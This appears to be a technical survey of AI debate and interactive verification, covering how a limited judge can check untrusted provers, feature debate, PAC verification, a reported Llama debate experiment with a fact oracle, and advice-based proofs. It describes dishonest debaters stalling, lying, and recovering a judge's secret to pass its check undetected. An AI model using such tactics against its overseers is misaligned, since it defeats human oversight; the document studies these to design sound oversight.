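The best rule for replies sets in advance which facts can answer which. For example, if debater 1 presents fact 1, debater 2 can win only by presenting fact 2. Any other reply implies that fact 2 favours debater 1. The listener therefore learns from what debater 2 leaves out, even though the five facts are independent and equally important.

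Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people already reason this way. They asked students to counter evidence that education had declined in Bangkok by choosing evidence of improvement from one of four other cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the city closest to Bangkok, although distance had no bearing on the question.

In the last row of the table, debater 1 may lie when naming the three facts. A debater who has three can name them safely. If he has fewer, any list he gives contains a fact that debater 2 can disprove. The listener never errs and has to check only one fact. Bob helps Judge A in the same way when he picks out the false entry. Glazer and Rubinstein also cite a 1995 paper in which Lipman and Seppi argue that "little provability" is enough for an equilibrium in which the listener believes a party unless someone refutes its claim.

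### Judging who has more evidence

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) extends this approach to cases in which both sides have some verifiable evidence. For example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician does not know which economist has the 32 and has time to check only four examples from each. Both can supply four, so four examples do not show which of them has the 32.

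The politician can, however, make the task harder by adding an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have suitable ones. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 but only 70 ways to choose four from 8. Heckett and Conitzer have the politician randomly select about 0.45 percent of all possible sets of four and announce them as preferred. The economist with 32 examples can then present about 162 preferred sets on average, while the economist with 8 usually has none. If both present preferred sets, a table of random choices made in advance decides the winner. When the economists know each other's examples, the politician picks the wrong one less than once in 28,000 debates.

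If the economists don't know each other's examples, the politician can rank all the sets at random for each economist and choose the economist who presents the higher-ranked set. The wrong economist then wins about once in 515 debates.

This accuracy depends on the right side having many more provable arguments and on the politician being able to check all eight examples. An economist who submits a false example loses immediately. The set of rules would be enormous, because the politician recognises 200 historical periods and there are about 65 million ways to choose four of them. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a set of rules with no errors exists is NP-complete. A judge who lacks only information may therefore need a lot of computation to design the best debate.

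## Judges who can look up a few facts or draw samples

Judge B cannot learn the total of an unseen list through debate. Many real judges also lack data but, unlike B, can get a little of it without trusting anyone's word. For example, an auditor can open some of a company's files, and a hospital can test a new diagnostic program on some of its patients.

### Revealing one feature at a time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model such a judge with a game they call *feature debate*. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some function *f* of these features, which also lies between 0 and 1.

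1. Alice and Bob, who know every feature, each state an answer.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*.
3. The judge, who knows how likely each possible world was at the outset, works out the average value of *f* over the worlds that fit the 2*N* revealed features.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins.

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters reveal only true values, because the judge can verify any one feature and this deters lying, as it does in the game with the cat's pixels. Their judge calculates perfectly but will hear only 2*N* facts. It is also naive and does not consider why a debater revealed one feature rather than another.

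Suppose a contract has four clauses, each of which is fair (1) or unfair (0) with equal probability, and the question is whether all four are fair. In fact they are. If *N* is 4, Alice reveals all four and the judge's estimate is 1. If *N* is 3, she can reveal only three, and Bob uses his turns on facts unrelated to the contract. One clause is still unknown, so the estimate is 1/2. The debaters can foresee this and want to be close to the judge's estimate, so both do best to answer 1/2 instead of 1. With ten clauses and *N* still 3, seven are unknown and the estimate is 1/128.

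Truth wins whenever *f* depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without the other's help. But Kovařík and Carey show that if *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can average 1/2 and can reach the maximum of 1 in the worst world. The error averages 1/2 when *f* asks whether the number of ones is odd, since a single unknown feature leaves the judge's estimate at 1/2 whatever the others are. An error of 1 requires features that can take any value between 0 and 1. If a clause counts as fair only when its feature is exactly 1, the judge gives any unrevealed clause zero probability of being fair and keeps the estimate at 0 until Alice has revealed every clause.

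Bob can also stall. He might reveal that the contract relies on a repealed law, and Alice then has to use a turn to reveal that a later law restored it. The judge returns to their earlier view, but Alice has one turn fewer. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which the honest debater needs many turns to answer one such revelation.

In other debates the last speaker always wins. Suppose there are ten features, each equal to 1 with probability 1 percent, and the question is again whether the number of ones is odd. If all ten happen to be 1 and the debaters reveal them in turn, each revelation reverses the judge's answer and leaves the judge more than 90 percent sure of the new one. A developer can look for this problem by running a debate in both orders. If good debaters bring the judge's estimate to 0.1 in one order and 0.9 in the other, at least one of the answers that optimal debaters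 might give is off by at least 0.4, whatever the truth is.

Some questions are easier. Suppose 12 witnesses give statistically independent evidence, and each debater calls five of them, strongest first. If the last witness each debater calls doubles the odds in that debater's favour, neither of the two remaining witnesses can change the odds by more than a factor of two. A judge who ends at odds of 8 to 1 therefore knows that hearing all 12 witnesses would give odds between 2 to 1 and 32 to 1. The judge can also get close to the truth if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. When *f* can vary by at most 1 and the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, the error after 25 rounds is at most 1/32.

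The difficult cases depend heavily on the rule that nobody can make a claim about many features at once. Irving and colleagues' debates have no such rule. In a feature debate about the total of 1,024 numbers, one debater would have to reveal all of them. Judge A settles the same question with one lookup, because Alice has to state subtotals and Bob can choose which one to dispute. Halving works equally well for the contract and for the odd-or-even question. Kovařík and Carey call such high-level claims critical for the success of debate and leave them to future work.

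A commenter on their online summary of the paper objected that a polynomial-time judge who only updates on revealed facts can solve problems in P, not PSPACE. Kovařík agreed that the paper's examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other's claims. He still expected similar failures in other formats, because any judge can only follow explanations up to some length.

### Proofs about an input the judge mostly skips

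Judge A needs only one lookup because Bob says where to look. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) studies the kind of proof that Chen and colleagues adapted for a lawyer's answers. In these proofs, a judge with one untrusted prover reads a few positions of a long input and has to reject it only if it is *far* from every valid input, for example if it differs from each in at least 10 percent of positions.

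The judge needs this concession because one changed entry is as hard to catch here as one flipped oracle answer. Suppose each of 1,024 entries is 0 or 1, and Alice claims that exactly 512 of them are 1, when the true count is 511 because entry 17 is 0. Alice can argue as if entry 17 were 1, and a judge who reads 32 entries at random has about a 3 percent chance of reading entry 17.

Larger lies are much easier to catch. If only 409 entries are 1, any list with 512 ones differs from the real one in at least 103 places. If Alice wrote out such a list, 32 random comparisons would expose her about 97 percent of the time. But reading her list would take the judge as long as reading the real one, so a useful protocol also has to keep her messages short. Rothblum and colleagues achieve this for every problem in *NC*, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.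 For an input of length *n*, the judge reads roughly √*n* positions and exchanges roughly √*n* bits with the prover, but this takes many rounds. A two-round version needs roughly *n*^(3/4) of each. For 1,024 entries, that is 181 instead of 32, ignoring smaller factors.

The guarantee can be useless if a single entry can greatly change the answer. Suppose a list of whole numbers adds up to 1,000 and Alice claims it adds up to 50,000. Raising one entry by 49,000 would make her claim true, so the list is one change away from a valid one, and the judge may accept her claim. Chen and colleagues need robust computations for the same reason.

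### Checking a conclusion with less data than it took to reach

Some judges can only draw samples and cannot choose which facts to look up. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic program can collect a sample of cases but cannot look up future patients. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether such a buyer can check a program with less data than the seller needed to train it. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training correctly is not enough, because the seller may have trained on skewed data.

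They call the task *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples. Let *L*(*h*) be the probability that a classifier *h* mislabels a random case, and *L*(*H*) the lowest such error that any classifier in a class *H* can achieve. With high probability, the judge must end up either rejecting or with an *h* for which

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε

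and an honest prover must be able to avoid rejection. The judge can estimate *L*(*h*) from a modest sample. The difficulty is *L*(*H*). If the program is wrong about 15 percent of patients, that could be the best any program of its kind can do, or it could be very poor.

A prover can sometimes supply evidence that nothing much better exists. Suppose every program in the class diagnoses an illness when a blood test result is above some cut-off. The seller points out that 10 percent of all patients are ill but score below 30, and another 10 percent are healthy but score above 50. A cut-off of 30 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a lower cut-off wrongly diagnoses everyone in the second. Every cut-off therefore has an error of at least 10 percent, and the hospital needs only a small sample to check that the two groups are as large as the seller says.

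Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to classifiers made up of *d* cut-offs. The prover describes *d* pairs of groups, and the judge checks them all together with about √*d* samples, whereas learning such a classifier takes about *d*. With 10,000 cut-offs, the judge needs roughly 100 samples and a learner needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than the formula above because it allows twice the lowest possible error plus ε. Learning to that weaker standard still takes about *d* samples. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves a lower bound of order √*d* on the number of samples the judge needs.

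Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class of classifiers for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning, whatever access to the data the prover has. Each classifier in the class assigns the label 0 to exactly half of the possible cases, although the correct label is always 1. The best classifier is the one whose mislabelled cases come up least often, and the judge can identify it only by learning a good deal about how often each case occurs.

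The prover may also have a better kind of access, such as choosing which experiments to run while the judge only receives random results. For a broad class of functions that includes decision trees, the judge can ask the prover to run a set of experiments that includes some whose results the judge already knows. The prover cannot tell which ones these are, so it risks being caught if it lies.

Similar savings exist for questions about an unknown distribution. In *Verifying The Unseen*, Herman and Rothblum (2022) consider a source that produces one of *N* possible outcomes each time it is sampled. Estimating how many different outcomes occur takes on the order of *N*/log *N* samples without help, but only about √*N* with an untrusted prover and two messages. If *N* is a million, this reduces the sample from about 72,000 to about 1,000, again ignoring constants. In this protocol, the judge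 has to keep some random choices secret. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), a protocol in which the judge's coin tosses are public uses about *N*^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 when *N* is a million, and nobody knows whether the gap between *N*^(2/3) and √*N* can be closed.

A judge who draws fewer than √*N* samples lacks the information to check some claims. Suppose Alice claims that all million outcomes are equally likely, but only a random half of them ever occur. In either case, a judge who draws 100 samples will see 100 different outcomes about 99 percent of the time, and nothing about them shows which case is real. Alice can therefore imitate an honest prover. Repeats become common only at around 1,000 samples.

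The prover may need a lot of data too. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) cites a later result by Herman and Rothblum. If the honest prover also works from a sample much smaller than *N*, this result rules out any useful saving for several such properties, including whether all outcomes are equally likely.

Couteau and colleagues count collecting cases separately from evaluating them, which may require an expert. Suppose a company claims that 80 percent of its chatbot's answers are useful, and an auditor wants to detect an error of *g* = 1 percentage point. The auditor collects about 1/*g*², or 10,000, conversations and sends them to the company, which labels each one. The auditor confirms that the labels match the claimed rate, then independently evaluates about 1/*g*, or 100, of the conversations. If the company had to falsify 1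 percent of the labels to reach 80 percent, the auditor would find at least one false label 63 percent of the time with 100 checks and 95 percent of the time with 300.

The company thus takes over most of the evaluating, but it cannot reduce the number of conversations the auditor has to collect. Couteau and colleagues prove that, however long the two parties talk, the auditor needs a sample of order 1/*g*² unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. But if a program that both parties have generates the test cases from random seeds, the auditor needs to generate only about 100 cases. The program and the chatbot together determine the exact rate, so this auditor has limited computation but no missing information.

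| What the judge wants to know | Samples without a prover | Samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly best classifier with *d* cut-offs | about *d* | about √*d* |
| The best classifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' hard class | about *d* | about *d* |
| How many of *N* outcomes occur | about *N*/log *N* | about √*N* |
| A rate to within *g* | about 1/*g*² | about 1/*g*², but only 1/*g* evaluations |

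The auditor and the company may also honestly disagree about what counts as useful. If they disagree completely about 1 percent of conversations and agree about the rest, Couteau and colleagues' protocol works only for errors of more than 2 percentage points. In general, *g* must be more than twice the average disagreement.

### Debaters who have to learn how the judge decides

In most of these models the prover or debater knows how the judge will decide, but a debater in training has to learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this as a learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also suspect that AI systems' advantage over people will come less from computation than from facts the systems have learned and people have not.

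In each round of Lechner and colleagues' model, a new question arrives and Alice predicts yes or no. She and Bob then exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one is real. The correct answer is the one that Alice could defend before the real judge against every reply. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer, and the verdict can be wrong if they argued badly. The researchers count how often Alice's prediction is wrong.

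Lechner and colleagues start with debaters who cooperate to learn the truth. An adversary picks the questions and the verdicts, provided that at least one possible judge could have given all of those verdicts. The *debate learning dimension* is the largest number of mistakes this adversary can force. They prove that this number is exactly the best guarantee that cooperating debaters can achieve without randomising.

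Minimizing worst-case losses is a poor goal for opposed debaters. If Alice already knows how to defend the truth, Bob loses every round whatever he says, so all his strategies have the same worst-case losses, including one that never makes a serious objection. Lechner and colleagues instead measure his *regret*, which leaves out the rounds he could not have won. They show that Alice's mistakes never exceed the two debaters' combined regret.

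Even so, they give an example in which opposed debaters with the lowest possible worst-case regret are wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge announces correctly whatever the debaters say. The answer to every other question is no, but on each one Alice has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, so a good opponent can beat her half the time. No strategy can do better than this in the worst case, so a strategy that guesses at random whenever the special question comes up also counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, that strategy keeps being wrong half the time.

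Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should consider training debaters to cooperate. The example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an Alice who remembered the first verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake on that question. She could learn despite the opposition, but her goal gives her no reason to.

Their result about mistaken verdicts does not depend on the debaters opposing each other. Suppose there are 20 possible arguments. Either the answer is no, or it is yes and just one of the 20 will convince the judge. Two debaters who together try two new arguments per round find out which case holds within ten rounds. If they alternate between predicting yes and no until then, they make five mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first *k* times. The debaters then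 have to try each argument *k* + 1 times before they can rule it out, so the search takes about *k* times as long and they make more mistakes.

In general, if the debate learning dimension is *d*, then *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. Learning from verdicts can be far more sensitive to errors than learning from labels, where the number of mistakes grows roughly as *k* plus smaller terms when *k* labels are wrong.

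### A judge with a few questions about an invented world

An experimenter reported on an AI forum in 2026 that a few lookups can be worse than none. The AI system Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, including their politics and history, so that no judge could know the facts beforehand. The experimenter produced 106 questions that required combining several facts, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy.

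Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, read the description and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the wrong answer. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B, and saw only the debate. Before deciding, it could ask another copy of the large model whether the description supported a given assertion. This fact oracle was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each judge decided 318 debates, three per question, at each query limit up to five. The large judge also decided 39 debates with 20 queries.

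| Queries allowed | Wrong side won, large judge | Wrong side won, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60 percent of the large judge's cases, the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For instance, when the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty without dispute, the oracle replied "no". It should have replied "not addressed", because the description reported the payment but did not mention a dispute. In about 80 percent of the small judge's cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

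For the large judge, the first row of the table represents six wrong verdicts and the second 28, a substantial difference. The small judge's increase from 59 to 68 could easily be chance. The large judge's perfect score with 20 queries could easily be chance too, because a judge with a 1.9 percent error rate would get 39 debates in a row right nearly half the time. The low error rate without any access suggests that the dishonest debaters were not very good. A perfect liar would have left the judge guessing, and a judge facing better liars would have more to gain from a lookup.

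Judge A never has to decide what to look up or what the result means, and never misreads an entry. In the experiment, the judge chose which assertion to check, the oracle sometimes misread the text, and neither debater could reply to its answers.

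## Background knowledge as an advice string

Neither judge in the debates about invented continents could have learned about the continents beforehand, but human judges usually have some background knowledge. A lawyer, for example, has studied contract law before opening a contract. Complexity theorists can represent such knowledge as an advice string, which is the same for every problem of a given length.

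### What a textbook can hold

A polynomial-time judge with polynomial-length advice can solve the problems in the class *P/poly*. Ronald de Haan (2024), in the lecture *Non-Uniform Complexity*, describes it in two equivalent ways, through advice and through circuits. A yes-or-no problem is in P/poly if there are a polynomial-time algorithm *M* and, for each length *n*, a string αₙ of polynomial length such that, for every input *x* of length *n*,

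the answer to *x* is yes exactly when *M*(*x*, αₙ) = 1.

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates. It takes inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each length *n*. P/poly is also the class of problems whose circuits need only polynomially many gates. Given such circuits, the advice αₙ can be a description of the circuit for length *n*, which *M* then simulates. Conversely, if *M* solves the problem with advice αₙ, a circuit can simulate *M* on inputs of length *n* with αₙ wired in as constants.

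Neither definition requires that anyone can find the string. Suppose the answer for every input of length *n* is yes if the *n*th program on some numbered list eventually stops, and no otherwise. No algorithm can decide this for every *n*, but one bit of advice per length is enough, so P/poly contains problems that no computer can solve.

Advice is a good model of general knowledge acquired before the case arrives. Suppose a doctor records 40 yes-or-no findings about each patient and has to decide whether to prescribe a drug. A textbook can explain what the findings mean, but it cannot contain the result of a blood test that nobody has run on this patient. If two patients have the same findings but only one has a dangerous blood value, the doctor sees the same *x* and has the same textbook in both cases. Advice therefore cannot supply this kind of missing information, just as it could not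 give Judge B the total of an unseen list.

Advice can supply missing information about the world in general. A doctor who does not know that a drug harms people with a certain gene cannot deduce it from the patient's chart, but could learn it from one sentence in a textbook. The formal model does not distinguish advice that someone had to discover by experiment from advice that someone could have calculated, because it treats the problem as one fixed function *f* from inputs to answers.

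Textbooks can encode only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for prescribing. Forty findings can occur in 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a rule assigns a yes or a no to each, so there are 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion rules. A textbook of 1,000 pages with 3,000 characters per page holds about 24 million bits, so a doctor with a fixed way of reading can get at most 2 to the power of 24 million different rules from textbooks of this length. In general, advice of length *p*(*n*) picks out at most 2^*p*(*n*) of the 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of *n* bits. The choice of *M* adds only a fixed number of bits, so for any polynomial *p* the share of functions covered shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

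In *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly*, Aaronson illustrates this with a thesis adviser who is too busy to learn what her students are working on, so she gives them all the same advice. She needs 2ⁿ bits to prepare them for every question about an arbitrary *f*. Choosing the advice at random and letting the students be wrong a third of the time reduces the length by at most a constant factor.

We can conclude little about any particular subject from the counting argument, because almost all Boolean functions are patternless tables that nobody would ask about. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lies outside P/poly. The main evidence that some do is a theorem that Karp and Lipton proved in 1980, which can be read naturally as a debate. Suppose Bob makes a move, Alice replies, and the question is whether she always has a winning reply. If short advice were enough to find winning replies, Alice could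 speak first and state the advice. Bob would then move, and the judge would use the advice to work out Alice's reply and check that it wins. The judge would not need to trust the advice, since bad advice would only fail to produce a winning reply. Alice could then speak first and still settle the questions that had required her to speak second, so every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into the second level, which most theorists do not expect.

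### How few bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on how much the judge must read, published in February 2026, relies heavily on built-in knowledge. All parties know the function *f*, and both debaters see the input *x*. One debater argues that *f*(*x*) is yes and the other that it is no. They have unlimited computing power and take turns writing bits. The judge then reads bits of the input and the transcript one at a time, choosing each based on the bits already read. The *debate query complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read such that the honest debater can always force the right verdict. It does not include the length of the transcript or the judge's computation.

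An upper bound comes from cross-examination, with each step reduced to a single gate:

1. Alice, who says the answer is no, writes down the output of every gate in a circuit for *f*.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If there is none, he can name the final gate, and he wins if Alice's own transcript has it say yes.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, then the gate's output and its two inputs.

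A circuit with *s* gates needs log₂ *s* bits to number them, so

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 of which are Bob's gate number. If the 1,024 numbers have 16 bits each, a simple circuit that adds them and compares the total with 50,000 has roughly 130,000 gates. For that circuit, the judge reads about 21 bits, while the list has 16,384.

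Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a version closer to halving. The debaters start at the final gate and move backwards, and one of them chooses an input at each gate until they reach a bit of *x*. The judge has to read every choice, so the number of bits it reads is the circuit's depth plus 1. If a million gates form 1,000 layers, that is 1,001 bits instead of 23.

The judge can't do much better than this. The position of the first bit the judge reads is fixed, the second can be in one of two places depending on the first, the third in one of four, and so on. A judge who reads *l* bits can therefore reach at most 2^*l* − 1 positions across all possible debates. If the judge can never reach an input bit, flipping it cannot change which debater can win, so a function that depends on all *n* input bits needs more than log₂ *n* queries. Deciding whether the number of ones among 1,024 bits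 is odd thus takes at least 11 queries. A circuit of 1,023 gates, each comparing two bits, gives an upper bound of 13.

Choosing at random which bits to read saves the judge at most a few queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge who is wrong at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries.

They also show why larger lower bounds will be hard to find. If someone proved that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 queries, the upper bound would imply that its circuits have at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound they cite for such circuits is about 5*n*.

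### The table the judge already has

Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}

where O(log *n*) means at most some constant times log *n*. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with polynomial-length advice.

To show that every problem in PSPACE/poly needs few queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate before a polynomial-time judge and turn that judge into a polynomial-size circuit. After the debate, Alice writes out the circuit's computation gate by gate, and Bob names a wrong gate. The new judge reads the number of that gate and three more bits, a total of O(log *n*) bits.

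For the other direction, the proof starts with a judge who reads *a* log₂ *n* bits. Across all possible series of answers, this judge can reach fewer than *n*^*a* positions, so the debaters can leave out any round the judge would never read, and the debate becomes polynomially long. A polynomial-length table can then list which position to read after each series of answers and which verdict to give at the end. The polynomial-time judge receives this table as advice.

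The table holds the judge's built-in knowledge. With 23 queries, it can have more than eight million reading instructions, and it has to lead to the right verdict for every input of the given length. The judge in the circuit protocol likewise has to know what kind of gate Bob has named and which wires lead into it. A diagram with this information for an arbitrary circuit of a million gates takes up about 42 million bits. The judge reads only the line for the named gate, but that line has to be correct. When a short rule generates the circuit, as it does for adding up a list, the judge can work out the line from the rule. Otherwise, someone trustworthy has to have drawn the diagram beforehand.

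DQC counts none of this knowledge. For example, in the problem about whether the *n*th program stops, the answer is the same for every input of length *n*. A judge with the right bit built in therefore gives the correct verdict without reading anything, so the DQC is zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Any function that depends on every bit of such an input needs at least 20. Their method takes 43 queries if the circuit for the original polynomial-time judge has *n*² gates, and 63 if it has *n*³, which are still small numbers. Outside PSPACE/poly, though, the saving can almost disappear. A table of roughly 2^*l* × (*l* + 2) bits can describe any judge who reads *l* bits, and counting these tables as we counted textbooks shows that almost every function of 1,000 bits requires about 990 queries.

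The judge in this model may read any part of the input, so no information about the case is missing, but the judge has limited time to read it. The 23 bits measure how much of one case the judge has to read and don't include the expertise needed to understand those bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how the number of queries changes when the judge also has to consult human values.

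### One secret number

The theorem holds even if both debaters know the judge's table. If the advice is secret, the judge needs only one prover and can check far more. In *Quantum Information and the PCP Theorem* (2005), Raz proved that a judge with a short quantum state as advice can settle any yes-or-no problem by putting one question to an untrusted prover. Aaronson pointed out that the proof makes no essential use of quantum mechanics. A short random string can replace the quantum state, provided that the prover knows the distribution the string comes from but not the string itself.

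In a small example, let *f*(*a*, *b*) be 1 if the bits *a* and *b* are equal and 0 if they are not. Its four answers stand for a table of 2ⁿ answers that is too long for the judge to keep. We extend *f* to a polynomial, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE. Aaronson (2018), in *PDQP/qpoly = ALL*, uses the only such polynomial in which no variable has a power higher than 1. Here it is

*f̃*(*a*, *b*) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *ab* = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*

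and we again calculate in the field of whole numbers from 0 to 100. Before any question arises, someone the judge trusts picks a random point, say (5, 7), and calculates *f̃*(5, 7) = 1 − 5 − 7 + 70 = 59. The judge receives the point and the value and keeps both secret from Alice.

1. The judge wants to know *f*(1, 0) and finds the line through (1, 0) and (5, 7). Its points are (1 + 4*t*, 7*t*), with the question at *t* = 0 and the secret point at *t* = 1.
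2. The judge tells Alice which line it is by naming (1, 0) and some other point on it, such as (2, 27). She cannot tell which of the line's points is the secret one.
3. Alice states the value of *f̃* at all 101 points of the line. If she is honest, her values are those of 3*t* + 56*t*².
4. The judge checks that her values fit a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 2 and that the value at *t* = 1 is 59. If so, the judge accepts her value at *t* = 0, which is 0, so the bits are not equal.

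To make the judge believe that the bits are equal, Alice has to send a polynomial of degree at most 2 that differs from the true one and has the value 1 at *t* = 0. The two polynomials can agree at no more than two of the other 100 points. The secret point is equally likely to be any of those 100, so her lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/100.

Longer inputs make the advice only slightly longer. For inputs of 1,000 bits and a field with about 10¹² elements, the secret point has 1,000 coordinates, and the point and its value together take about 40,000 bits, while the full table of answers would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Alice sends the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 1,000, since the line has too many points to list. A lie goes undetected with probability about one in a billion.

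The judge's secret works because its value depends on every answer in the table. If *f*(1, 0) were 1 instead of 0, *f̃*(5, 7) would be 29 instead of 59. Changing that one answer changes the value at about 98 percent of points. If the judge had instead memorised one ordinary entry of the table, it could have caught only lies about that entry. Because the secret depends on every answer, the result also does not conflict with the argument about B's two lists, in which everything B knew was the same in both worlds.

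The judge's questions must also depend on the secret advice. Aaronson proves that if Alice lectures and the judge asks nothing, *u* bits of advice and a *w*-bit lecture suffice for inputs of *n* bits only if *u*(*w* + 1) is at least proportional to 2ⁿ. For 40-bit inputs, that could mean a million bits of each, ignoring constants. Without advice, a judge can always replace questions that depend on secret coin tosses with questions chosen openly at random, though the proof becomes somewhat longer. With secret advice, the same replacement limits the judge to NP/poly, the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time judge can check with public advice.

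| What the judge has in advance | Who helps | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A public string | Nobody | P/poly |
| A secret random string | One prover, who answers a question unrelated to it | NP/poly |
| A public string | Two competing debaters | PSPACE/poly |
| A secret random string | One prover, who answers a question that depends on it | Every yes-or-no problem |

Human background knowledge is more like a public string. Most of what a lawyer or a doctor knows comes from books that an AI system may also have read. People also remember separate facts, not numbers computed from all the facts together.

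### Who could prepare the secret

The value 59 depends on all four answers, and with *n*-bit inputs the value depends on all 2ⁿ, so whoever prepares the advice must in general know the whole table. Aaronson's *Are Quantum States Exponentially Long Vectors?* describes a "benevolent wizard" who can prepare any advice but does not know which input will come. Only such a wizard could prepare the advice for the problem of which programs stop. Alice would need similar powers, because the polynomial along the line also depends on the whole table. The theorem therefore offers no practical way to check answers that nobody can work out.

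But if the table is short enough to go through once, the judge can prepare the secret alone. Cormode, Thaler and Yi (2011), in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, consider a business that uploads its data to a cloud company and keeps no copy. Suppose Judge B saw the 1,024 numbers once, one at a time, but had no room to store them. The position of an entry takes ten bits, so the list is a table with *n* = 10. B picks a secret point with ten coordinates before the list begins. As each entry arrives, B multiplies it by a weight that depends on its position and the secret point, and adds the result to a running sum. At the end, the sum is the value of the list's polynomial at the secret point, and B has stored only 11 numbers.

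B could have kept a running total in the same way, but only if B had known in advance that someone would ask for it. The 11 numbers let B check Alice's answer to a question nobody had thought of when the list went by, such as what entry 17 was. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication*, adapted Raz's protocol to do this with one question and one reply. For a list of *n* bits, the judge's memory and the messages need only grow slightly faster than log *n*. If the judge's message could not depend on which entry the judge wants, the memory and messages would have to grow at least as fast as √*n*, which is more than 30,000 for a billion entries.

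In experiments with a longer protocol for adding up squares, Cormode and colleagues found that the judge could process about 21 million entries a second. Neither the judge's memory nor the proof exceeded a kilobyte, even with gigabytes of data. The judge rejected every proof that the researchers altered.

This B is no longer missing information in the way the original B was. The running sum depends on the true list, so it will almost certainly differ if entry 17 was 39 and not 40. A judge who never saw the list would have to get the 11 numbers from someone who did, and trust that person, much as B had to trust whoever signed the entries.

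### Using the secret twice

If Alice found out that the secret point was (5, 7), she could reply with 1 + 58*t*. This gives 59 at *t* = 1, so it would pass the judge's check, and 1 at *t* = 0, so the judge would believe that 1 and 0 are equal. Aaronson notes that if provers always knew the random string, the string would be no more useful than ordinary public advice.

The judge reveals the secret point to Alice by using it a second time. Suppose the next question is *f*(0, 1), and the judge sends Alice the line through (0, 1) and (5, 7). She has now seen two different lines through the secret point, and because two such lines cross at most once, the crossing must be that point. She can then calculate that *f̃* is 59 there and lie about *f*(0, 1) without any risk of being caught. For this reason, Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their protocols as supporting only "one-shot" queries.

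A judge with many questions can keep a separate secret for each. In the example with inputs of 1,000 bits, 100 questions would take about four million bits of advice. Raz also shows how to get several answers from one secret if the judge asks all the questions at once, before seeing any answers. For two questions, the judge sends Alice the plane that contains both questions and the secret point, and she describes the polynomial on that plane. The length of her description grows exponentially with the number of questions. Protocols that are secure only against provers with limited computing power can often reuse their secrets, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues.

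If Alice is an AI system, the judge could also rewind her between questions, as Guan and colleagues do in a different protocol. Unless she kept notes elsewhere, she would know only one line at a time and could not look for a crossing.

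## Replacing missing knowledge with long computation or experiment

An advice string represents what the judge learned before seeing the case. AI systems train on far more text than anyone could read, so they may know things that even an expert judge never learned. One way to model this gap is to assume that people could work out the same things for themselves given enough time. The judge's missing knowledge can then be treated as a lack of time, and the methods for limited computation apply.

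### A second oracle

The doubly-efficient model has one oracle, *O*, which represents human judgment and always answers yes or no. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds an oracle *D* for what the debaters know, and lets either oracle return ⊥, meaning "I don't know".

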